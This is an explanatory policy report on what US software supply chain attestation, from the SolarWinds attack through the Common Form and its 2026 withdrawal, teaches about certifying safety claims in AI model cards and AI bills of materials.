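# What Software Supply Chain Attestation Teaches About Certifying AI Model Safety Claims

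## What is attestation, and how does it apply to software and to AI models?

An attestation is a formal statement, by a person or a machine, that something specified is true. A software company makes one when its chief executive signs a form confirming that the company develops its products securely. Buyers rely on such statements because they can rarely examine the products themselves. From 2022 to January 2026, the US government told its agencies to collect attestations from software suppliers and encouraged suppliers to list their products' components. AI developers now publish documents with a similar purpose, describing how they tested a model and what they believe it will and will not do. The software record is older and provides evidence about how far buyers can trust what a supplier certifies about itself.

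### The SolarWinds attack

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, which organisations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. Many US federal agencies ran it. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds's network, as early as January 2019 according to the chief executive, and tested its access by adding test code to Orion. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes what followed in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). In February 2020 the attackers began to put malicious code into a file that SolarWinds then included in its regular updates. Customers could download the infected versions from late March to early June. Once installed, the file did nothing for about two weeks to avoid notice, then gathered information about the customer's system and sent it to the attackers, who picked the victims they wanted.

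SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update, and that the attackers then compromised fewer than 100 of them. A National Security Council official said the attackers breached nine federal agencies.

Software companies write source code and then run a build process, which turns that code into the program customers install. They then add a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that lets customers confirm who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. In the SolarWinds attack, the malicious file carried a signature from the company's own legitimate certificate, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* (2020), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This was probably because the attackers inserted their code at an early stage,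 before SolarWinds signed the finished file, as Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* describes. Customers who took the usual precaution of checking the signature would have correctly confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds, but the check could not reveal that someone else had tampered with the build.

SolarWinds did not know either. The attackers took care to hide from its developers, and the company had already investigated two customer support incidents that it later thought might be connected, according to GovCIO Media's *SolarWinds Provides Update on Major Hack Amid New CISA Venture*. Neither investigation found the code. The campaign came to light only after the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021).

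An attestation can be false because the signer is dishonest or because the signer does not know the truth. Suppose a SolarWinds executive had signed a form in the spring of 2020 confirming that the company built Orion in a secure environment. The statement would have been false, though the executive might have believed it. A statement that SolarWinds did publish about its own security later became the subject of a lawsuit.

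### Why buyers accept statements

President Biden responded to SolarWinds and other incidents with Executive Order 14028 in May 2021. Its premise was that the development of commercial software "often lacks transparency". CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023), the public notice for the form that suppliers would sign, repeats this line. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to write guidance.

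NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance* advised agencies not to ordinarily request the raw records of development, such as access logs, source code, and the output of security scans. These records take considerable expertise to interpret, and each one captures a single moment in a small part of the process. They often contain proprietary information or details that an attacker could use, so an agency that collects them has more secrets to protect. NIST recommended that agencies request summary documents instead and accept a supplier's own statement unless a risk assessment called for something stronger. It also warned that asking for more may raise suppliers' costs, and so their prices.

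These are good reasons for a single agency with a small security staff. They are weaker for the government as a whole, which could pay one expert body to inspect a supplier once for every agency that buys from it.

### The vocabulary for software

NIST took its definitions from international standards on conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that a product or process meets a set of requirements. When the producer declares that it meets them, NIST calls this first-party attestation or self-attestation. The purchaser can also attest to the producer's conformity, though this has played little part in US practice. If an organisation independent of both checks conformity, NIST calls this a third-party assessment. Records that serve as evidence for any of these statements are called artifacts.

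A technical attestation is a cryptographically signed, machine-readable record of how someone built or tested a piece of software. For example, the computer that runs a build can issue a signed record of which source code went in, which tools it used and which file came out. A buyer's computer can then check the file it received against that record. Such a record is one form of provenance, the history of where a component came from and how it was made.

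A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Modern programs consist largely of parts that other people wrote, many of them open source, and those parts contain parts of their own. NIST's *Software Security in Supply Chains* compares the list to the ingredient label on packaged food. Below is part of one entry from an automatically generated SBOM for deepface, an open-source face recognition project. The full version appears in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of SBOM quality.

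```
"name": "facenet-pytorch",
"version": "2.5.3",
"licenses": [{"license": {"id": "MIT"}}],
"purl": "pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3"
```

The entry names a package that deepface includes and gives its exact version, its licence terms (MIT is a permissive open-source licence) and a standard identifier that software can look up in a database. The current American baseline, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, adds fields including the producer of each component and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file does). If a supplier leaves a field empty, CISA wants it to state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

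Buyers use these lists mainly to find known flaws. O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues (2025), in *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security*, reviewed 40 studies and found that 45 per cent discussed this use, more than any other. When researchers publish a flaw in version 2.5.3 of some package, an organisation with complete lists can search them and learn within minutes which of its products contain that version. Buyers need tools and staff to run that search, and NIST cautioned that agencies without them would probably see little improvement. An SBOM would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the infected file was SolarWinds' own component and a correct list would have included it under its usual name.

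The deepface entry also omits how often the package mistakes one face for another. That omission hardly matters for ordinary software, because nobody expects an ingredient list to describe performance. But someone buying an AI model mostly wants to know how it performs and behaves.

### The vocabulary for AI

A model card is a developer's document on a model's intended use, training, test results and limits. With each major release, leading laboratories publish a longer version called a system card, which can run to hundreds of pages. Much of the safety material in these documents comes from safety evaluations, in which testers check whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, or behaves badly in situations they have set up. They might give it several hundred hacking exercises and count how many it completes, or try to persuade it to give instructions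 that it should withhold.

A safety claim is a developer's conclusion from such tests that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or behaves within stated limits, under stated conditions. For example, a developer might claim that "with its safeguards active, the model gave people without scientific training no significant help in making a biological weapon." Such claims usually name a capability, a group of users and a condition (here, the safeguards), and they rest on a judgement, in this case about what counts as significant. Because the test score describes only one set of trials, the developer also has to argue that those trials resemble what real users will do.

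An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a machine-readable list of a model's datasets, base models, licences, software and documentation. Governments tend to call it an "SBOM for AI", and CyberScoop noted that the two names refer to the same thing. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for these lists, divided into seven groups. One group covers details of the list itself, such as its author and date. The others cover the AI system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

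Some of this is as checkable as the deepface entry. Under the G7 guidance, a developer records a hash of the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and a buyer can compute the hash and compare the two. But the developer also describes each model's capabilities and known weaknesses, which no scanner can determine from a file. An AIBOM therefore mixes facts about what went into a system with the developer's opinion of how it performs, and a buyer should not trust the opinion more because it is in the same file as the hash.

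### Five questions for any attestation

The same five questions apply to a signed form, a machine's record and a model card:

1. What exactly does the maker of the statement claim?
2. Who signs it?
3. What evidence stands behind it?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows if it is false?

The US government asked software suppliers to sign a document called the Common Form, whose text is in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024). The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signs to claim that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently follows a list of secure development practices. This is a claim about the company's conduct, and a company can follow every practice on the list and still ship a product with a serious flaw.

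A supplier may attach evidence to the form, but a signature is enough to complete it. CISA estimated that a response would take three hours and twenty minutes, including the time to gather the data, so it probably did not expect much new investigation. A supplier may instead submit a report from an approved assessor, in which case nobody at the company needs to sign. A wilfully false answer may be a federal crime, but that does not cover the executive in the SolarWinds example, who was wrong in good faith. An agency may also stop using a supplier's software if the supplier leaves information out.

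A model card is different and vaguer on these points. A single card contains dozens of claims of different kinds, from the languages a model handles to the invented sentence about biological weapons. The developer publishes it in the company's name, usually without an officer's signature. The evidence for a safety claim is the developer's own evaluations, which the card generally only summarizes, so readers see scores but not most of the questions, the model's answers or the grading. Some developers invite outside testers before a release, but the card creates no duty to do so. The card also carries no warning about penalties. If a claim turns out to be false, the consequences depend on the buyer's contract and whichever laws apply to the statement.

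The card is therefore weaker than the Common Form on signature, checking and penalties, but it often provides more evidence. A developer that publishes test scores has shown the reader some evidence, while a supplier could complete the Common Form without attaching any.

The two documents also cover different things. NIST wanted software suppliers to attest to their continuing practices, which it thought was usually more valuable than attesting to one release. A signature on CISA's Common Form is therefore binding for later versions of the product, until the supplier notifies agencies that its practices have changed. A safety claim cannot carry over to later versions in this way, because it concerns how one version of a model behaves, and further training can change that behaviour even if the developer's procedures stay the same.

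### An argument to test

In 2023 CISA reasoned that "since AI is software", AI models and the data they depend on belong in SBOMs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) cites this statement in support of AIBOMs. Later official guidance is more careful. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group agreed that AI systems are software systems and that the ordinary SBOM remains valid for them, but added its own elements. CISA wrote in July 2026 that AI software may require more than the standard fields. These statements all concern inventories, so they do not show that a promise about a model's behaviour resembles a promise about a company's development practices. That comparison still has to be tested against the record.

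There is a reasonable case for applying the lessons of software attestation to AI models. In both markets the maker knows far more than the buyer, profits from the sale and writes the statement on which the buyer relies. If software attestations failed because suppliers signed them without checking, or because agencies filed them unread, model cards could fail for the same reasons. The case against is that a development practice leaves records an auditor can inspect, whereas a safety claim is partly a prediction about untested situations. Some failures may also be peculiar to software. If the main trouble with SBOMs proves to be that scanning tools miss components, that would be a warning for AIBOMs, but it would have little bearing on whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

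## What did the US government require of software suppliers, and why did it stop?

The US government told agencies in September 2022 to collect attestations from software suppliers, but the standard form was not released until March 2024. In its last week, the Biden administration ordered CISA to start checking the attestations. The Trump administration cancelled the checks in June 2025 and the requirement itself in January 2026, 22 months after the form's release.

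### From a presidential order to a rule for agencies

Executive Order 14028 placed duties on federal agencies rather than directly on suppliers. In it, Biden asked NIST for guidance and instructed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, to make them follow that guidance. The text in the Federal Register (2021) lists ten subjects for the guidance, including separate build environments, automated checks for vulnerabilities, records of where code came from, an SBOM for each product, and attestation by the supplier. Biden also wanted these duties in contracts, so he gave the Department of Homeland Security a year to recommend wording for the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases.

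NIST responded on 4 February 2022 by issuing the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a list of recommended practices, and accompanying supply chain guidance (OMB, 2022). Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on software transparency, later called the SSDF "a solid tool" that was "not designed for compliance or measurement", Cybersecurity Dive reported. But OMB needed something a supplier could confirm with a signature.

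OMB's director, Shalanda Young, made the guidance binding on agencies on 14 September 2022 in memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). Agencies had to obtain a supplier's self-attestation before using software that the supplier had developed, or changed in a major version, after that date. The rule covered operating systems, cloud services and products containing software. Agencies had 270 days to collect self-attestations for "critical software", such as programs with special access to a computer's resources, and a year for the rest.

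CISA had 120 days to produce a common form but did not publish a first draft until April 2023. On 9 June, two days before the first collection deadline, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) postponed that deadline. This second memorandum, M-23-16, gave agencies three months from OMB's approval of the form to collect statements for critical software and six months for everything else. CISA released the final form on 11 March 2024 (*Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, 2024), which put the deadlines in June and September.

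Young also narrowed the rule. Agencies did not need statements from the makers of components inside a product, because the company selling the finished product was in the best position to secure it. They also did not need statements for free, publicly available programs such as web browsers, because users cannot negotiate with the makers. The rule depended on the government's buying power, so it had little effect on products the government did not buy. A government that relied on freely downloadable AI models would face the same difficulty.

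### What the signer confirmed

The Common Form has four main commitments, the first of which has six parts. The table paraphrases CISA's released text and quotes the words that leave room for judgement.

| Practice | What the company confirms | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Separation | It separates and protects each environment where it develops or builds software | None |
| 1b. Trust relationships | It regularly logs, monitors and audits the connections that give people and systems access | None |
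| 1c. Logins | It enforces multi-factor authentication and conditional access, which grants or refuses entry according to the circumstances | "in a manner that minimizes security risk" |
| 1d. Risky tools | It documents, and keeps to a minimum, software that creates undue risk in those environments | "consistent and reasonable steps" |
| 1e. Encryption | It encrypts sensitive data such as credentials | "to the extent practicable and based on risk" |
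| 1f. Defence | It monitors its operations continuously and responds to incidents | "as necessary" |
| 2. Source code | It uses automated tools or similar processes to address the security of its own code and of third-party components | "good-faith effort" |
| 3. Provenance | It keeps records of where its own code and third-party components came from | "to the greatest extent feasible" |
| 4. Vulnerabilities | It checks for flaws continually and before releases, has a policy or process for addressing them before release, and accepts and acts on reports from outsiders | "in a timely fashion" |

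Practices 1a and 1b are the firmest, and they bear most directly on the SolarWinds attack, in which the intruders worked inside the build process. The fourth practice is weaker than it looks, because a company must have a policy or process for dealing with flaws before release but does not promise to ship products without known flaws.

CISA's reference table links the form's commitments to only four of the ten subjects in Biden's order. The missing subjects include the one on SBOMs and both on giving purchasers evidence of compliance. A supplier could sign a single company-wide attestation covering everything it sold to the government.

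### How the wording changed

CISA's first draft asked an executive to attest that the company "presently makes consistent use" of the practices and, in a second sentence, that it consistently satisfied every requirement. After receiving 110 comments, CISA published a revised draft in November 2023 that added "to the best of my knowledge" to both sentences. The final form kept the qualified first sentence and dropped the second. It therefore covers only what one executive knows about the company, which gives the signer less reason to investigate.

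Federal News Network presented this knowledge qualifier and "good-faith effort" together as CISA's answer to worries about liability and burden, but only the knowledge qualifier was new. "Good-faith effort" was already in the April 2023 draft. CISA also softened the promise on provenance. In the first draft, a supplier promised to maintain provenance data for its own and third-party code. The final version added "to the greatest extent feasible", as JD Supra's *CISA Opens Repository for Submission of Software Security Attestation Forms* pointed out.

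The rules on who could sign changed twice. The first draft accepted the chief executive or any employee the chief executive designated. The second accepted only the chief executive or chief operating officer. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, objected that this would burden large vendors with many products, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. CISA's final form again allows a designee, but the designee must have authority to bind the company.

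The Coalition won a second change to the form. The earlier wording had suppliers promise to notify "all impacted agencies" if they stopped following the practices. Suppliers could not always do this, because one agency may share software with another without the supplier's knowledge. The final version requires them to notify only the agencies to which they submitted the form.

Some of the softening was reasonable. A company that uses thousands of open-source components can rarely trace every one, and an executive who promised otherwise would have been signing something false. CISA also tightened one clause, so a company that publishes deadlines for handling reported flaws now attests that it meets them. Still, a supplier that traces almost nothing and one that traces almost everything can both honestly sign the provenance commitment, and an agency cannot tell them apart from the forms.

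### Suppliers that could not sign

A third-party assessment could replace the signature only if it covered every element of the form and the assessor had either certification from FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, or written approval from an agency official. Young also allowed agencies to require an outside assessment if the software was critical enough.

Agencies could still use some software from vendors that could not fully attest, although CyberScoop summarised the rule as a ban on buying from vendors that could not attest. M-22-18 created this exception and M-23-16 tightened it. Suppose a payroll software company could confirm everything except provenance, because it had never recorded where its older components came from. It would tell the agency, describe what it was doing to limit the risk, and submit a plan of action with dates for closing the gap. Under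 the 2022 memorandum, the agency could use the software if it found this satisfactory. From June 2023, the agency also had to ask OMB for an extension and enclose the company's plan. If it did not ask, the plan was invalid and the agency had to stop using the product.

An extension gave an agency more time to meet a requirement. A waiver exempted it from a requirement for a limited period. Waivers were available only in exceptional circumstances, and the agency had to explain how it would reduce the risk in the meantime.

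CISA expected plans of action to be common. In November 2023, it estimated that 16,688 suppliers would submit the form for the first time and that 14,105 would each spend six hours writing a plan. If all the suppliers writing plans were first-time submitters, CISA expected more than four in five first-time submitters to fall short on at least one practice. These figures were a forecast for budgeting paperwork, but they suggest that the government knew most suppliers were not yet doing what the form described.

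### Were SBOMs ever mandatory?

No rule required every supplier to provide an SBOM, though many people believe one did. Shortly after Biden signed the order, Howard wrote in *Biden Executive Order on Cybersecurity Calls for Enhanced Software Supply Chain Security*, an article for the software company Sonatype, that any company selling software to the government would have to supply one. The title of a trade article on the 2026 withdrawal, *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, also implies that such a rule existed.

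The order mentions "a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for each product" as a subject for NIST's guidance, but OMB decided what agencies had to collect. Under its memo M-22-18, agencies "are required to obtain a self-attestation", whereas an SBOM "may be required by the agency in solicitation requirements", meaning the document that invites bids. Agencies were to decide whether to require one based on how critical the software was, or on their own judgement.

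M-22-18 specifically makes SBOMs optional, and M-23-16 did not change that. The best argument for a mandate is that Young told agencies to comply with NIST's guidance as a whole, which covers SBOMs, but the specific sentence should prevail over the general one. CISA's drafts of the form said that agencies might ask for an SBOM, and the final version does not mention them. Inside Government Contracts, the law firm Covington's blog, also interprets M-22-18 as leaving the choice to agencies. Individual agencies could require an SBOM in particular contracts, and they still can.

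### The checks that never began

By January 2025 the government had a form and an online repository for receiving it, but no programme for finding out whether the statements were true. Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on 16 January. He complained in it that some suppliers committed to security practices and then left well-known, exploitable flaws in their products. The plan, set out in the Federal Register's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), had several steps:

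1. OMB would recommend contract language requiring suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestations, summary evidence to support them, and a list of their civilian agency customers.
2. The council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation would review the language and take steps to write it into the purchasing rules.
3. CISA would verify that every form was complete, and continuously test a sample of them against the evidence.
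4. If a form failed, CISA would notify the supplier and the agency and consider the supplier's response.
5. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results by supplier and software version, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

This would have supplied what the Common Form most lacked, a central body to check suppliers' claims and a visible consequence for failing. But the evidence would still have come from the suppliers, in summary form, so a careful but dishonest company might have passed. The checks also depended on the change to the purchasing rules, which under the order's timetable would have come in mid-2025 at the earliest.

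Trump removed the plan before then by signing Executive Order 14306 on 6 June 2025, which struck out the whole passage on attestations (*Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, Federal Register, 2025). The White House was rolling back "burdensome" software requirements, according to GovCIO Media's *Trump Overhauls Federal Cybersecurity with New Executive Order*. Trump kept Biden's instruction to NIST to update the SSDF but dropped the instructions to carry the update into M-22-18 and the Common Form, so NIST would keep revising the practices while the form that suppliers signed stayed the same.

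The duty to collect forms lasted another seven months. Crowell's *Software De-Simplified*, a law firm's summary, reports that many in the industry had already taken the June order as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

### The withdrawal and the arguments over it

Russell Vought, Trump's OMB director, ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. His memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), rescinded both of Young's memoranda. He wrote that they had "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", diverted agencies from designing requirements to suit their own needs, and ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

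Vought gave no evidence for these judgements. "Unproven" is partly fair, since agencies' final deadline for collecting forms had passed only sixteen months earlier. But Trump had cancelled the sample checks that would have shown whether the statements were true. The point about hardware is correct, though it justifies adding a rule for hardware, not dropping the one for software.

The complaint about burden is harder to settle. CISA had estimated that the form would cost the public about $13.3 million, or roughly $800 for each supplier it expected to submit one. Nicholas Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the form took about three hours. Neither estimate includes the cost of adopting the practices. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable said that companies with many products and versions still had substantial paperwork, and that some agencies sent additional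 questions. Some companies told him that agencies wanted attestations for products "well past their end of life", which suppliers could not honestly give. James Lewis, a former government official, thought the real burden was suppliers' fear of liability for false statements.

Trade associations supported the withdrawal. The Business Software Alliance argued that the form was difficult to implement consistently and diverted resources from managing real risk. Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council praised the move away from prescriptive mandates. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, said that M-22-18 had made suppliers a target for liability before anyone had established which practices worked.

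Another practitioner in the same article objected that Vought had called the SSDF unproven and then recommended it. This slightly misreads Vought, who was criticizing the "accounting processes" for collecting statements. But the objection does reveal a gap in his argument, because if the practices are worth following, agencies need some way to learn whether suppliers follow them.

The former officials' best reply was that some agencies lack the resources to design their own approach. Friedman wrote that the form was meant to help those agencies and to spare vendors dozens of different sets of requirements. Leiserson called attestation a "backstop" that made it easier to bring a claim against a supplier that broke its commitments, and said that removing it without a replacement was a step backward.

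M-22-18 already let agencies ask for more than the form, including outside assessments and SBOMs, which weakens Vought's case for tailoring. The memorandum set a minimum, and removing it mostly benefits agencies that want to ask for less. The industry's position has a problem too. Bitko also urged the White House to "guard against fragmented, agency-specific requirements", but letting each agency decide is likely to produce them. Schwartz warned that this could increase the burden on companies without necessarily improving security. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) also predicted more uncertainty for sellers.

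How the government withdrew the requirement matters to anyone designing a similar scheme for AI. Biden had planned since 2021 to write attestation into the purchasing regulations, but the work was unfinished when he left office. The requirement still rested on OMB memoranda, so a new OMB director could end it with a four-paragraph memorandum.

### What agencies may still ask for

Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and write assurance policies that match their own risk assessments. They may use the Common Form, and they may write contracts that require a supplier to provide a current SBOM on request. For cloud services, Vought advised them to specify that the SBOM must describe the live system that customers use. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* describes the earlier tools as now discretionary.

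Executive Order 14028 remained in place, including its instruction to OMB to require agencies to follow NIST's guidance. Vought's memorandum does not mention that instruction. The copy of the form in *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), which GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, uses, expires on 31 March 2027. Federal paperwork rules bar agencies from collecting information on a form without valid clearance, so agencies can keep using it after that date only if it is renewed.

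CISA has published two documents on software security since the withdrawal. On 29 July 2026 it issued a new SBOM baseline, replacing the one from 2021. Smith (2026), in *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*, reports that it adds ten data fields and that the NSA, the FBI and 15 international agencies were co-authors. Vought had referred agencies to the draft, so those that request SBOMs now have a final definition to use in their contracts. The other document is guidance for agencies on patching and assessing open-source software, which Jamison (2026) describes in *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*. It appears to fulfil a task from Executive Order 14144 that Trump kept. Neither document requires agencies to collect attestations again. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration was also revising how agencies certify technology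 for use, which could eventually produce new government-wide standards for software security.

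## How many suppliers complied, and did agencies use what they received?

There is no public count of the suppliers that signed the Common Form. The available evidence comes from audits, one department's purchasing procedure, a vendor's survey and a closed meeting of officials. It suggests that agencies collected forms unevenly and that some lacked the software inventories they needed to collect them all. There is little evidence that agencies tested the claims in the forms they received. Agencies did no better with SBOMs, because they could request them but usually could not require them.

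### What the government expected

In April 2023, CISA first estimated that suppliers would submit 2,689 new forms a year and resubmit half that number after major software changes. It based the estimate on contracts that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), its parent department, had awarded from 2019 to 2022 for computing, telecommunications, and professional and management support. The estimate covered only DHS, and other agencies that wanted to use the form had to send OMB their own estimates.

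By November 2023 the estimate had grown sixfold, to 16,688 first-time respondents. CISA did not explain the increase or say which agencies the new figures covered. The April procedure implies that they still covered only DHS, although a sixfold increase would be easier to explain if CISA had begun counting the whole government. The 16,688 figure therefore cannot serve as the number of suppliers that should have signed across the government. It is safer to compare it with the 14,105 expected plans of action, since both figures come from the same notice.

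The published arithmetic is also inconsistent. CISA expected three responses from each first-time respondent, at three hours and twenty minutes each, which comes to about 167,000 hours for all first-time respondents. The notice gives 83,432, half that total.

The time estimate has a weak basis too. CISA borrowed the three hours from earlier paperwork it considered similar, on telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. It assigned those hours to a software tester and the other twenty minutes to the company's chief information security officer. It allowed no time for the executive who would sign, although the signature was supposed to make senior management answerable for the claim.

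### A repository with no published count

CISA opened an online repository for the forms on 18 March 2024, a week after releasing the final version (*Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live*, 2024). Suppliers could upload a form and supporting evidence once, and officials from different agencies could read them and add notes for their own organisation. This was a sensible design because it spared suppliers from answering the same request from dozens of agencies.

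The federal data catalogue's entry for the repository, CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, classifies the data as "non-public" and does not state how many forms the repository holds. CISA and OMB do not appear to have published a count elsewhere. In January 2025, OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) referred to new metrics for tracking how far agencies had implemented the attestation rules. Vought withdrew the rules a year later.

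Without a count, outsiders cannot tell whether most suppliers signed, refused or never received a request. They also cannot tell how many relied on plans of action, or whether companies that signed had fewer security failures than those that did not. They therefore cannot use public data to check Vought's description of the process as "unproven" or his critics' view that the form was useful.

A count of forms alone would not settle these questions, because one form could cover a whole company or a single version of one product. Suppliers could also email a form to an agency as a PDF instead of submitting it to the repository. CISA also publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so it is better placed than anyone to compare the suppliers on that list with those that signed. The comparison would need to adjust for how widely agencies use each product.

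### A vendor's survey of readiness

Lineaje, which sells software supply chain security tools, surveyed just over 100 security professionals at the 2024 RSA Conference and announced the results in *80% of Organizations are not Prepared to Meet CISA's June Software Development* (2024). According to Lineaje, only 20 per cent of the companies affected by the form were ready for the June deadline, and 84 per cent of respondents' companies had not made SBOMs part of their development process. Respondents most often blamed budgets (45 per cent) and staffing (36 per cent).

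Lineaje profits when companies feel unprepared, and its survey has other problems. Sixty-five per cent of respondents had never heard of Executive Order 14028, which suggests that many had no role in selling to the government. Lineaje's announcement does not give the number who worked for companies that had to submit the form, so the 20 per cent may be based on a few dozen answers or fewer. Federal Times (2024) described the respondents as mostly software contractors, a detail missing from the announcement. Lineaje also wrongly said that the order had made SBOMs mandatory.

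The survey is reasonable evidence that many security staff knew little about the requirement a few weeks before it took effect, but it does not show how many companies later signed. An unprepared company could still sign, and a security engineer might not know that the legal department had already signed.

Lineaje surveyed 100 professionals at the same conference in 2025. According to *Survey Surfaces Uneven Adoption of SBOMs to Secure Software*, 48 per cent said their organisations were falling behind on SBOM requirements, and 47 per cent had not started or were still evaluating tools. These figures may not show progress from the previous year's 84 per cent, because the questions were different and the respondents probably were too.

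### Collecting forms without a common purchasing rule

OMB's memoranda did not require any company to supply a form, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors*. Such a requirement depended on a change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, but the draft rule was unfinished when collection began, and OMB sent it back for revision in 2024.

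Some officials who would have to collect the forms doubted that this could work. Joanne Woytek ran SEWP, a NASA contract through which agencies across the government buy technology. At an industry event, she called the policy's aim "admirable" but said that many thousands of companies sold software, some with two or three employees. "Most of them don't know how to spell NIST," she said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newest Software Cybersecurity Rule Draws Jeers from Agencies*. Her colleague Kanitra Tyler hoped suppliers would publish their forms or CISA would store them, so that NASA would not have to collect them itself. NASA was holding full workshops on how to collect them if necessary.

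Agencies then took different approaches, and Wiley Rein's *Policy Patches* (2024) called the result "fragmented and, frankly, confusing." GSA explained to contractors who had to provide a form and when, for both new contracts and extensions of existing ones, but some agencies issued no guidance. CISA contacted companies whose software it believed it was using. Some contractors asked their own subcontractors for forms, although the Common Form did not require this.

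The Commerce Department's procedure shows what collection looked like in an agency that did prepare. Its acting chief information officer and its senior procurement executive, Higgins and Bradley, in *Interim Procedures for the Collection of Secure Software Development Attestations*, set out steps to follow from 8 June 2024 until the purchasing rule arrived. Suppose an office wanted to buy a new program to manage its employees' passwords:

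1. The office would complete a checklist asking whether it was buying software, whether the software was critical, and whether an exception applied, such as a release date before the rule began.
2. It would look for an existing form in CISA's repository or on the supplier's website. If it found one, it would fill in an online questionnaire and tell the contracting officer that the attestation process was complete.
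3. If it found none, the contracting officer would write to the vendor and ask for one.
4. If the supplier sent some other document instead, the office would have to apply for an extension.
5. If the supplier sent nothing adequate, the office would look for a different product. If no alternative existed, it could seek a waiver, and the purchase would stop until OMB replied. A refusal would cancel the purchase.

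This gave the requirement some force, since a missing form could block a contract, even for a very small purchase. However, none of the published steps told staff to question the form's contents, ask for evidence or compare the supplier's answers with its security history, so a signed form was enough. The procedure also covered only critical software and generally left out changes to existing contracts, so a program the department already used could go without a form until the next new order.

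Commerce was at least clear about what it would accept, but defence suppliers complained that the Pentagon was not. MeriTalk, citing a Pentagon summary of more than 400 industry responses, reported that suppliers were unsure what counted as a valid attestation, what evidence it needed and how often they had to renew it. The companies broadly agreed on good development practice and were mostly asking how to demonstrate it.

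### What the auditors found

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) reported in April 2024 that CISA, NIST and OMB had fully completed 16 of the 17 software supply chain tasks in Executive Order 14028 and partly completed the other. These were mostly leadership tasks, such as issuing guidance, so the count doesn't show whether other agencies were collecting forms. The unfinished task was CISA's list of the software categories that counted as critical, which agencies needed because they were due to start collecting forms for critical software two months later. Commerce referred its staff to NIST's general definition instead.

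Annual security reviews by inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each agency, came closer to showing what happened in practice. *The DoD's FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (DoD OIG, 2025) found that Defense Department officials "did not consistently" collect self-attestations. The inspector general recommended that the department identify all the third-party software it used, critical or not, and then collect the forms. The official acting as chief information officer agreed, but the recommendations were still open when the report appeared in April 2025, ten months after the deadline for critical software. The report gave no collection rate, so the department may have been missing a few forms or most of them.

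Agencies cannot request a form for every product unless they know which products they have. Other audits found the same weakness in their inventories. FedScoop reported that the Environmental Protection Agency lacked complete and accurate records of its systems and software. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, had not finished its software inventory procedures because a project to build a software registry had been cancelled, according to OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025).

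The auditors rated OPM's supply chain risk management at level three of five, "consistently implemented", and credited the agency with a strategy that covered contracts and purchasing. An agency could therefore score fairly well on supply chain policy without a finished list of the software the policy applied to.

### What officials said in private

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a one-day meeting on 9 July 2025 between three university researchers and 12 officials from six federal agencies. It does not name the officials or their agencies. The paper is the most direct account of what happened when agencies asked for SBOMs, but 12 people from agencies already interested in software security cannot represent the whole government.

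One official described vendors who avoided the question, said they could not produce an SBOM, or sent a partial one. Some acknowledged using open-source software but would not name the components. Vendors argued that agencies could not force them to provide a full list because the government did not directly require one. The officials agreed that the SBOM language was voluntary. Other participants were "horrified" by the pushback because they considered the list a first step towards finding out whether a product might be compromised.

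The officials had few good ways to respond. An agency could go to court to enforce a contract, but participants thought that would waste taxpayers' money. One large agency had used its buying power successfully, but smaller agencies can't do that, and sometimes no other vendor sells a suitable product. Another participant suggested observing how a vendor's program behaved and using the results to press for an SBOM.

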